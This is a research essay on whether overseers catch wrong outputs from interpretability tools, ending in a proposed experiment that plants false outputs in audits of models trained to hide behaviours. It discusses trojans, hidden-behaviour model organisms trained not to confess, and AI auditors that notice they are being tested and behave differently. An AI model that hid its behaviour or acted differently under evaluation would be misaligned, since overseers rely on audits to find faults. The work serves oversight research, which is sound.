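People have less reason to check a better tool. Suppose a tool is wrong 20% of the time, a check would catch 90% of its errors, and a right answer is worth 50 cents. Checking is then worth up to nine cents of effort. If the tool is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth just over two cents.

To test their account, the researchers asked 340 people to find the true exit of a maze among four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5%). Half of the participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall.

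Highlighting the path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In 50 × 50 mazes, people who saw the path followed wrong suggestions less often. The reported difference is 1.74, apparently on a log-odds scale, which would make the odds of following a wrong suggestion nearly six times as high without the path (95% interval 2.4 to 16). Scanning a highlighted path for walls takes much less work than solving a large maze.

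Another 170 people saw the path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), which are tedious to follow. They accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. In a further experiment, 114 people followed wrong suggestions less often when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. By the same logic, an auditor who loses nothing by approving a bad model has little reason to check, however dangerous the model is.

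In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. But the group was tiny, and software that can mark the crossing could also reject the suggestion without asking anyone.

The highlighted paths were accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so they exposed the error. A faulty interpretability tool would be more like a program that draws a valid path when the AI went through a wall. Making the drawing easier to read wouldn't help. The overseer would need a quick way to check the drawing against the model, as Anthropic's researchers did when they changed "vodka" to "champagne" and ran the model again.

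Links to evidence can also make outputs easier to check. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot's incorrect claims about data as less accurate when each claim linked to the steps of the analysis than when they saw code or no explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations built from extracts of the evidence did not make people more likely to follow wrong fact-checking advice than no explanation, but it warns that cherry-picked extracts could be highly persuasive. An SAE label that links to the ten texts with the highest activations has this problem. Those texts may all fit the label even if the feature means something else in other texts, in which case reading them would not reveal the error.

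### When people are unsure of the answer

People can check whether a path crosses a wall by looking closely, but many judgements can't be checked this way. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw LIME highlights of the words that counted most for and against it. Each participant saw 14 biographies that the AI had got right and five that it had got wrong, drawn from a set of 14 errors chosen by the researchers.

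They measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8

where 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five options. The easiest biography scored 0.1, which means that 92% of people gave the same answer. The hardest scored 0.66, which means that 47% did.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI's wrong prediction less often. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose and may have reversed for the hardest biographies. This change was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), so the evidence is fairly weak. Zhang and colleagues had also expected explanations to make no difference on easy decisions. Even on easy biographies, the AI's wrong predictions made people less accurate than they were without an AI, whether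 or not they saw highlights.

The title slightly overstates what the data show, because the score measures agreement, not knowledge. A biography that nearly everyone misjudged in the same way would count as easy. But the explanation is plausible. Someone who is sure that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the AI relied on a misleading word. Someone torn between "teacher" and "professor" learns which words the AI used, but not whether they point to the right answer.

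This is consistent with the maze experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that a difficult maze takes more effort but has one clear solution, whereas a difficult biography has several plausible answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that on law school admission questions, people given a language model's explanations agreed with the AI most often and also recovered from its errors most often. Those questions are hard, but people can check an argument about them against the printed text.

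An auditor who already knows what a model is hiding could easily spot a wrong label, but she wouldn't need the tool. When she doesn't know, she needs outputs that predict something she can test. If the tool reports "The model believes the user is Russian," she can change the prompt in ways that should alter the model's answers. "Feature 4,012 concerns deception" gives her much less to test, unless she can also steer the model with the feature.

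### Committing to an answer first

People don't always check even when they could. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think first. Their 199 participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

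Some people saw the suggestion at once, sometimes with the AI's stated confidence. Others had to decide before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Results did not differ significantly among these three ways of forcing people to think, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced thought |
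|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced thought more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better. Accuracy on all questions hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. Given that the AI was wrong on three of every 12 questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people answered correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with forced thought.

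Doubt about wrong suggestions therefore rose from 36% to 52%, and doubt about right ones from about 28% to 33%. That raises d′ from roughly 0.2 to 0.5. People became more cautious overall and also better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, although they were still poor at it.

The paper's abstract reports that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the average ratings show a milder dislike. People found the designs that forced them to think more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system were often not statistically significant. A greater concern for anyone choosing a design by its ratings is that people who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

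The gains were also uneven. When people had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, those who enjoy effortful thinking improved from 2% to 11% on questions where the AI was wrong. The others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant improvement.

An auditor could easily do something similar by writing down her verdict, and what she expects the tool to show, before she opens its output. This should help most when the output conflicts with what she wrote. If she expects a model to be safe and the tool wrongly reports no problem, nothing prompts her to look again.

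### Adding a second source of evidence

Another source could create that conflict if it doesn't share the tool's error. Yoo's study of policy reports included a package that combined key sentences from the passage with internal evidence about how a model had processed it. Reports based on this package scored 4.50 out of 5 for grounding in the passage, compared with 4.52 for reports based on key sentences alone and 3.25 for reports based only on internal evidence. Reviewers also found the reports based on both slightly more useful than those based on key sentences alone (4.92 compared with 4.68).

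In one case, the hybrid report identified both topics in the passage, a duty of confidentiality and a procedure for complaints, and got full marks for grounding. It still described the legal category imprecisely when covering the EU AI Act's exception for some high-risk systems.

Misuse of evidence rose from 1.00 with key sentences alone to 2.13 with the hybrid package, and it rose in all 60 cases. Some increase was almost inevitable, because reports based on key sentences alone had no internal evidence to misuse. Reports based only on internal evidence are a fairer comparison, and they scored 2.50. The key sentences may therefore have reduced misuse a little, but they didn't eliminate it.

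The hybrid package also had about 23 items, compared with three in the package of key sentences, so the gain in usefulness may have come from the amount of evidence. More importantly for noticing, Yoo never combined the key sentences with internal evidence from the wrong passage. The results show that an auditor can stay close to a text while using relevant internal evidence, but not that the text would help it recognise irrelevant evidence.

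Studies with people suggest that extra material helps when it gives them a reason to disagree. Combining text with saliency maps helped doctors when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), showing people arguments both for and against an AI's answer led them to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than showing the solution alone. No other format did both, and one-sided explanations and reasoning traces made people more likely to accept answers whether they were right or wrong.

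More detail from the same AI can make overseers less likely to notice errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people overrode wrong advice less often when the AI broke its advice down by type of data. Several consistent parts may look like independent confirmation to an overseer, even when one system produced them all. An auditor who compares two activation explainers trained in the same way faces the same risk.

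### Warnings and practice with known failures

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on whether people catch an AI's false statements. General warnings are common and easy to give, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects. One trial found that telling medical students "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

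*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that a disclaimer kept on the screen made people follow more of an AI's right advice and less of its wrong advice on law school admission questions. The disclaimer was the only method tested that significantly improved their overall score for appropriate reliance. Highlighting uncertain words mostly made people rely on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. On a second task, in which people estimated numbers, no method reliably improved appropriate reliance.

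More detailed warnings can change opinions without changing behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that tells users what they want to hear. Labels that described this tendency and its effects changed how people saw the AI, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a warning about an interpretability tool. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI's melanoma score for each of 15 skin lesions, with a reliability score and a saliency map. Beforehand, one group saw examples of confident predictions, another saw unconfident ones, a third saw one of each and a fourth saw none. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change both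 the prediction and the map.

Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no difference. The warning about instability changed people's ratings of individual cases, but reliably only when compared with the group that saw no examples. It had no clear effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for earlier differences between participants. People's ratings didn't come to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were wrong. The researchers measured trust but not decisions, so the study can't show whether anyone would have rejected more bad maps and kept the good ones.

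In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts to draw diagrams, and those who saw more failures later offered less money to use it. But someone can learn that a tool often fails without learning to recognise when it has failed. Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. According to its title, a trial cited in *PatchLens* (2026) found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

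A description of where the AI fails looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on an AI appropriately in three areas. For natural language autoencoders, the description could be that the theme is usually right, names and dates are often invented, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. An auditor would then know which parts to check, which they would not learn from a warning like "this tool can make mistakes".

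Practice with feedback may work better still, but these trials don't show whether it does. Vasconcelos and colleagues let participants practise on up to ten mazes, some with wrong suggestions, and told them each time whether their answer was correct. Every group had this training, so its effect is unknown. The 2026 trials don't show that practice with known failures makes people better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

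Instructions have had clearer effects on AI overseers. Language models told to verify conflicting results repeated fewer of a tool's errors. But warnings also made some smaller models reject correct outputs, so developers should test a warning's wording on correct outputs too.

### Checking the tool before anyone uses it

Tests should catch some errors before they reach an overseer. For example, a randomisation test can rule out a saliency method that ignores the model, so nobody has to spot the fault by looking at its maps. This matters because a bad explanation can be worse than none. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people tried to learn how an image classifier made decisions. Those who trained with a map that contained no information about the classifier predicted its decisions less well than those who trained without a map.

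*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar result in which deliberately wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at classifying birds. But a tool can pass a test of correctness and still confuse its users. The paper also reports that, for some datasets, people understood a model less well when the explanations were more correct, possibly because those explanations were more complex.

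Yoo argues that developers should also test the whole process with irrelevant evidence as a control. If an auditor writes an equally confident report when given internal evidence from another case, its citations of the right evidence are only weak evidence that it relied on them. This test can expose a careless auditor before a real audit, although it doesn't show which individual outputs are wrong.

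Advance checks work best on faults that a method repeats. They won't catch two transcripts mixed up on the day of the audit, or a label that fits the test texts but not the audit texts. They also provide little evidence that a tool works on a model that can influence it, unless the developer ran the checks on models that could do the same.

Overseers may also become less careful once a tool has passed a check, since people have less reason to verify a tool that rarely fails. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and an overseer catches half of them, so ten get through. If screening removes 15 of the wrong outputs and she stays as careful, two or three get through. If she stops checking because the tool has passed, all five do. Screening is still worthwhile in this example, but she loses about a third of its benefit by relaxing. The loss would be greater if all five remaining errors made dangerous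 models look safe.

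## How would one build such a test for the audit of a language model?

To tell whether a tool misled an overseer, an experimenter must already know what is wrong with the model. Researchers first solved this problem for image classifiers, by planting faults in them.

### Planted faults in image classifiers

A trojan is a fault that someone trains into a model so that a particular trigger produces a wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in an image classifier. For example, they took some training photographs that happened to contain a fork and changed their labels to "cicada". The classifier then labelled about 31% of new photographs with forks as cicadas.

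Nine tools each produced pictures of whatever pushes the classifier towards a given answer. For each tool, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to pick each trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools. Random guessing would give 12.5% correct answers. People got 47% right with the best single tool and only 49% with all nine.

Some outputs misled people, which these averages don't show. For the fork, 98 of 100 people chose the right answer from one tool's pictures, but only one did from another's. Guessing would have produced about 12 right answers, so the second tool's pictures probably looked more like one of the wrong options. Because the survey asked what the pictures resembled and not whether anyone doubted them, it evaluated only the tools. To test overseers, an experimenter would keep the known faults, but also control when the tool is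 wrong and record who notices.

Casper and colleagues warn that planted associations tend to be strong, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a real fault. The same could be true of faults planted in language models.

### Checking the hidden-behaviour models

AuditBench already provides 56 such language models. Sheshadri and colleagues made them by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Half the models learned from chats in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers tested each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour, and every model showed the behaviour more than the original Llama did.

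That check isn't enough, because narrow training can damage a model in ways that change what a tool finds in it. Wang, Bau and Wallace, in *How to train your model organism*, therefore compare each hidden-behaviour model with the model it came from in several ways:

- **Behaviour.** The model should show the behaviour in the right circumstances and only then. One of their models favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, so they also test it on matching cases without that trigger.
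- **General ability.** The model should still answer exam questions and chat about as well as the original.
- **Natural output.** A language model tries to tell the two models' written reasoning apart, and 50% accuracy is ideal. The researchers also turn the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text into words. If those words give the behaviour away, an interpretability tool has too easy a job.

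In a retest, 80 published models that each hide a simple decision rule reached only 85.7% of the original model's level for chat quality and 46.7% for natural reasoning. Retraining them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers recovered much of the loss. The logit lens improved most at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most.

The relationship between a model's general performance and how much a tool reveals is not consistent. Among the medical models with a racial bias, a similar tool revealed more about the bias in those with better medical accuracy. Among the models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at chat. These are correlations, so passing the checks doesn't guarantee that a tool will perform on a model as it would on a naturally faulty one, but failing them is still a good reason to leave a model out.

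A model that fails may be repairable. Wang and colleagues average its weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one medical model, q = 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. Moving further towards the original eventually weakened the bias, but along the way the model regained medical accuracy and wrote more natural reasoning.

The experiment also needs good models, which AuditBench lacks. An experimenter could make them by giving the same original model a similar amount of training on ordinary chats, plus a harmless habit such as preferring metric units. If the good models lacked this training, overseers might learn to recognise the bad ones by side effects of training unrelated to their behaviour. The habit also means that the tool has something harmless to detect in the good models.

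### Five groups of overseers

In this design, each overseer audits 20 models, ten of which have an unwanted behaviour. Overseers can chat with every model, and they report whether it has an unwanted behaviour and, if so, what it is. They are split into five groups that differ only in what the interpretability tool gives them.

| Group | What the tool gives the overseer | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
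| No tool | Nothing | None |
| Sound | The right output for every model | 0 of 20 |
| Shuffled | For four bad models, the output of a different bad model | 4 of 20 |
| Wrongly clean | For four bad models, an output with no sign of the behaviour | 4 of 20 |
| Wrongly incriminating | For four good models, an output that points to a behaviour they don't have | 4 of 20 |

One AuditBench model, for example, argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the sound group, the tool lists SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government. In the shuffled group, it lists features about animal suffering from the model with an excessive concern for animal welfare. In the wrongly clean group, it lists features about politeness and formatting from a good model. An overseer who defers to the tool would report a bias about animals in the shuffled group and approve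 the model in the wrongly clean group. One who asks the model about a particular bill could discover the real bias in both groups.

To produce a wrongly incriminating output, the experimenter attributes the governance features to a good model. An overseer can ask that model about the same bill and get a balanced summary. This is weaker evidence than a biased summary would be, because the model might show bias only with other bills. Overseers may therefore find it harder to clear a model than to show that one is biased, even if they doubt the tool equally in both cases.

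The group without a tool shows what overseers can find on their own. If they find a behaviour in only one audit out of ten, missing it after an output that wrongly shows no problem is little evidence of deference. The group given sound outputs shows how often overseers reject good outputs, and whether the tool is worth having. The experimenter first has to check that those outputs contain a useful sign of the behaviour. AuditBench's SAE tool gave little overall benefit on any type of model, so many of its real outputs probably don't.

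Each group of overseers also needs models with the same mix of training methods. When auditors could use tools to inspect the model's internals, their average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, but hardly changed on models trained on chats. If one group received more of the document-trained models, its overseers would appear better at using the tool.

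### Making wrong outputs look right

Overseers shouldn't be able to spot a planted failure by its appearance. The simplest way to prevent this is to copy a complete output from another model. Rewriting just one sentence of an activation explainer's description could introduce a change in style that overseers would notice.

The experimenter can test for traces that distinguish planted outputs from real ones with the method that Wang and colleagues use for written reasoning. The experimenter gives a language model a few labelled examples of real and planted outputs, then has it sort the rest. If it is right much more than half the time, the planted outputs need to be revised.

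The false outputs also have to be believable for the model in question. A false report of flattery suits a courteous model, for example, because its chats contain phrases that seem to support the report. People who won't take part in the main experiment could read ordinary chats with each model and rate how well each output fits. If the false outputs get lower ratings than the real ones, overseers could reject them without checking anything.

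Some planted outputs may be too hard to detect. In a pilot, experienced auditors could receive a model with its real output and the planted one, and try to identify the false one. If they can't do it in the time overseers will have, the experimenter should drop that planted output, because missing it wouldn't be evidence of deference. Yoo's shuffled policy reports lacked such a check.

### Giving overseers something to check against

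Chatting with the model is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the tool. The behaviour has to be hard enough to find that the tool matters, but a suspicious overseer must still be able to find it by chatting. Flattery, for example, would be too easy, because it appears in ordinary replies and most overseers would notice it whatever the tool reported. To choose behaviours of suitable difficulty, one could run a pilot without the tool and keep those that overseers find in roughly 30% to 70% of audits.

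Overseers will also want to rerun the tool. The experimenter could make it return the same wrong output each time, as it would if the method itself caused the error. An overseer who reruns the tool has shown some doubt, even if the second run reassures them. AI auditors should call the tool themselves, since they may trust its output less if it is given to them in the prompt.

A log of these actions can show why an overseer missed a failure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) is a close precedent from programming. In its main experiment, 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it.

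Each of these has a counterpart in the regulation example. One overseer asks the model whether it is honest and accepts its answer. Another asks about politics but never mentions a specific law. A third sees the model attack a bill and mistakes the attack for a fair summary of the arguments. All three approve the model, but the third needs different help from the other two.

After each audit, the overseer gives a verdict, a confidence rating and an open-ended answer about what they would do next. Two people who don't know which group the overseer was in then decide whether the answer and the log show doubt about the tool. The experimenter can use these decisions to calculate the rates of noticing and needless distrust, and then calculate d′ from those rates.

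### How often the tool should fail

Getting enough data requires many wrong outputs, which teach overseers to be suspicious. Airports face the same problem when they test baggage screeners. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system shows whether the image was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.

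*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1.2 million of these plants, which 728 screeners saw over four years. The airport in the study added them to 2.9% of bags, within the typical range of 1–4%. It also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose detection rate for plants was one standard deviation higher had almost 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item. Planted failures can therefore predict how people handle real ones, at least in a job where they see thousands of cases.

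An audit can't copy the airport's 2.9% failure rate, because each overseer would see too few wrong outputs to be scored reliably. Buser and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, took about 100 planted items per screener. At a rate of 2.9%, a screener would have to inspect about 3,450 bags to see that many. An overseer who audits 20 models at that rate would see fewer than one wrong output on average.

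Four wrong outputs in 20 is a compromise, and it probably makes overseers look more alert than they would be at work. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target in images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who monitor automation seem to show a similar effect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more failures when an automated system was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

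The noticing rate at a 20% failure rate is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a tool that fails once in 100 audits. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research consistently finds that people miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they become worse at distinguishing them. If the same applies to audits, d′, which measures how well overseers tell right outputs from wrong ones, should be a better guide to ordinary work than the noticing rate.

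Overseers shouldn't learn after each audit whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard task and a blood-cell task in which people became reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback. Auditors seldom find out whether their verdicts were correct, so withholding feedback is also more realistic.

A practice session full of wrong outputs could make overseers doubt correct ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare targets later but also caused more false alarms. If practice includes planted failures, every group with a tool should see the same ones.

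### How many overseers the test needs

Suppose overseers in one group notice 40% of wrong outputs, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in another group. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.4 and p₂ = 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95.

The formula assumes that all the judgements are independent. But each overseer judges four wrong outputs, and someone who misses one is more likely to miss the next. If m is the number of judgements per overseer and ρ is the correlation between them, the experimenter has to multiply n by

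1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four judgements and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1.9. The group then needs about 180 judgements, which means 45 overseers.

The right correlation is uncertain. In Skitka's flight simulator, about 23% of students followed all six wrong instructions, compared with the roughly 8% expected if everyone had been equally likely to follow each one. That difference fits a correlation of roughly 0.25. The reliability figures for baggage screeners imply only about 0.02, perhaps because these professionals have similar training and a miss depends mostly on the image. At that value, about 25 overseers per group would be enough, but it seems safer to plan for 0.3 because people may well differ in how habitually they defer to a tool.

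At 45 people per group, the full experiment needs 225 overseers and 4,500 audits. If each audit takes half an hour, that is 2,250 hours of skilled work. A first study could include only the sound and wrongly clean groups, which would take 90 people and 900 hours. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 50% against 60%, would take about 183 people per group.

The experimenter could also plant one failure per overseer, near the end of the 20 audits. This would better resemble using a tool that rarely fails, and it would avoid correlation between judgements by the same overseer. But each group would need 95 overseers and 1,900 audits, more than twice as many as with four failures each.

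Marks and colleagues ran an audit game in 2025 in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A game this small can show that an audit can succeed, but not whether wrong tool outputs make success less likely.

The number of models also matters. In the trojan experiment, the pictures from one tool led everyone to the right answer when the trigger was a sandwich, but almost nobody when it was a fork. If all 45 overseers saw the same four planted failures, the result could depend on one unusually easy case. The experimenter should rotate the failures across all ten bad models, or across all ten good models for the group that sees wrongly incriminating outputs, and the analysis should allow for differences between models as well as between people.

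AI auditors make thousands of audits affordable. But a thousand runs of one language model are repeated measurements of a single overseer, so they provide little evidence about how another model would behave. The experimenter would need to use several different models as auditors, and could use their results to choose the most informative cases for the human study.

### Whether planted failures are realistic

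Screeners sometimes recognise a planted bomb because it looks artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from an airport. In 34% of them, the screeners saw a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray and 8% of images of bags.

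The same researchers later measured how much some of these flaws matter. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), 83 screeners searched the images for threats. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through another object were not. The researchers estimate that without the oddly angled threats, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%. Although the flaws were common, this one made the screeners look only slightly better than they were.

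Screeners still caught a smaller share of real items in covert tests (79%) than of planted images. Planted failures in audits will probably also be more useful for comparing groups than for estimating how many real failures overseers would catch.

An experimenter can approximate a covert test by using the tool's own errors. Because the bad models' behaviours are known in advance, any real output that shows no sign of the behaviour is a natural false negative. Some overseers could receive these instead of the planted false negatives. If the overseers who notice more of the planted errors also notice more of the natural ones, the planted errors are measuring something useful.

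### Suspicion, deception and lost trust

Overseers who suspect a trick may check the tool far more than they would at work. The experimenter can reduce this problem by telling everyone who has the tool that its output is sometimes wrong, without saying how often. Airport screeners know about the planted images, and Skitka told her students that the aid could fail. The warning will make people more careful, which is another reason to treat the noticing rate as an overestimate.

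Overseers are deceived less if they know that they will see errors, even if they don't know that the experimenter planted them. The consent form could also say that some details of the study will be withheld until the end. Afterwards, the experimenter should explain which outputs were wrong and show how a check would have exposed each one. Giving the models a fictional name, such as AuditBench's "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", prevents false beliefs about a real product.

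How often the group given sound outputs rejects them is better evidence of suspicion than participants' own recollections. If that group rejects many outputs, the instructions have probably made everyone suspicious.

The experience could also put people off a tool that normally works. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks than on hard ones. An absurd planted error may therefore do more lasting damage to trust than a subtle one, and it is also a poorer test. The explanation at the end should include the tool's real error rate, so that people don't assume it matches the experiment's 20%.

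The timing of a failure may also matter. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), a study of automated driving, notes that one earlier experiment found late failures more harmful to trust than early ones, while another found the opposite. The researchers expected drivers to monitor the automation more closely after a failure and then relax as it worked again. If auditors do the same, they will check more carefully than usual in the audits just after a planted failure. The experimenter could measure this effect by planting failures at different points in the series of audits.

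Planting failures in real release audits would be riskier, because an overseer could approve a dangerous model based on a false output. The airport procedure suggests revealing each plant before anyone acts on the verdict, then repeating the audit with the real output. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only as plants may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no plant.

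Planted failures may not improve real audits. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. A second auditor who hasn't seen the tool's output might be a better use of the same time.

### AI auditors that recognise the test

AuditBench's models and code are public, so a newer AI auditor may have read about its 14 behaviours during training. It could then guess "opposes AI regulation" from one odd reply and appear to have noticed that an interpretability tool's output was wrong. Using new, unpublished behaviours would prevent this.

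An auditor could still infer from the fictional company or the short task that it is being tested, and check more carefully as a result. The experimenter can search its reasoning for signs of this inference and compare how often the auditor notices that the output is misleading in runs with and without them. But a model can make this inference without writing it down, and the runs that show these signs may also differ from the rest in other ways.

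A more realistic test starts from the record of an ordinary audit. The experimenter stops the record just before the auditor calls the tool, supplies the wrong output and lets the auditor continue. Everything up to that point is real work, so the auditor has fewer reasons to suspect a test. The experimenter must know the model's fault from another source, so this works only for audits of hidden-behaviour models or for old audits whose correct answer has since become clear.
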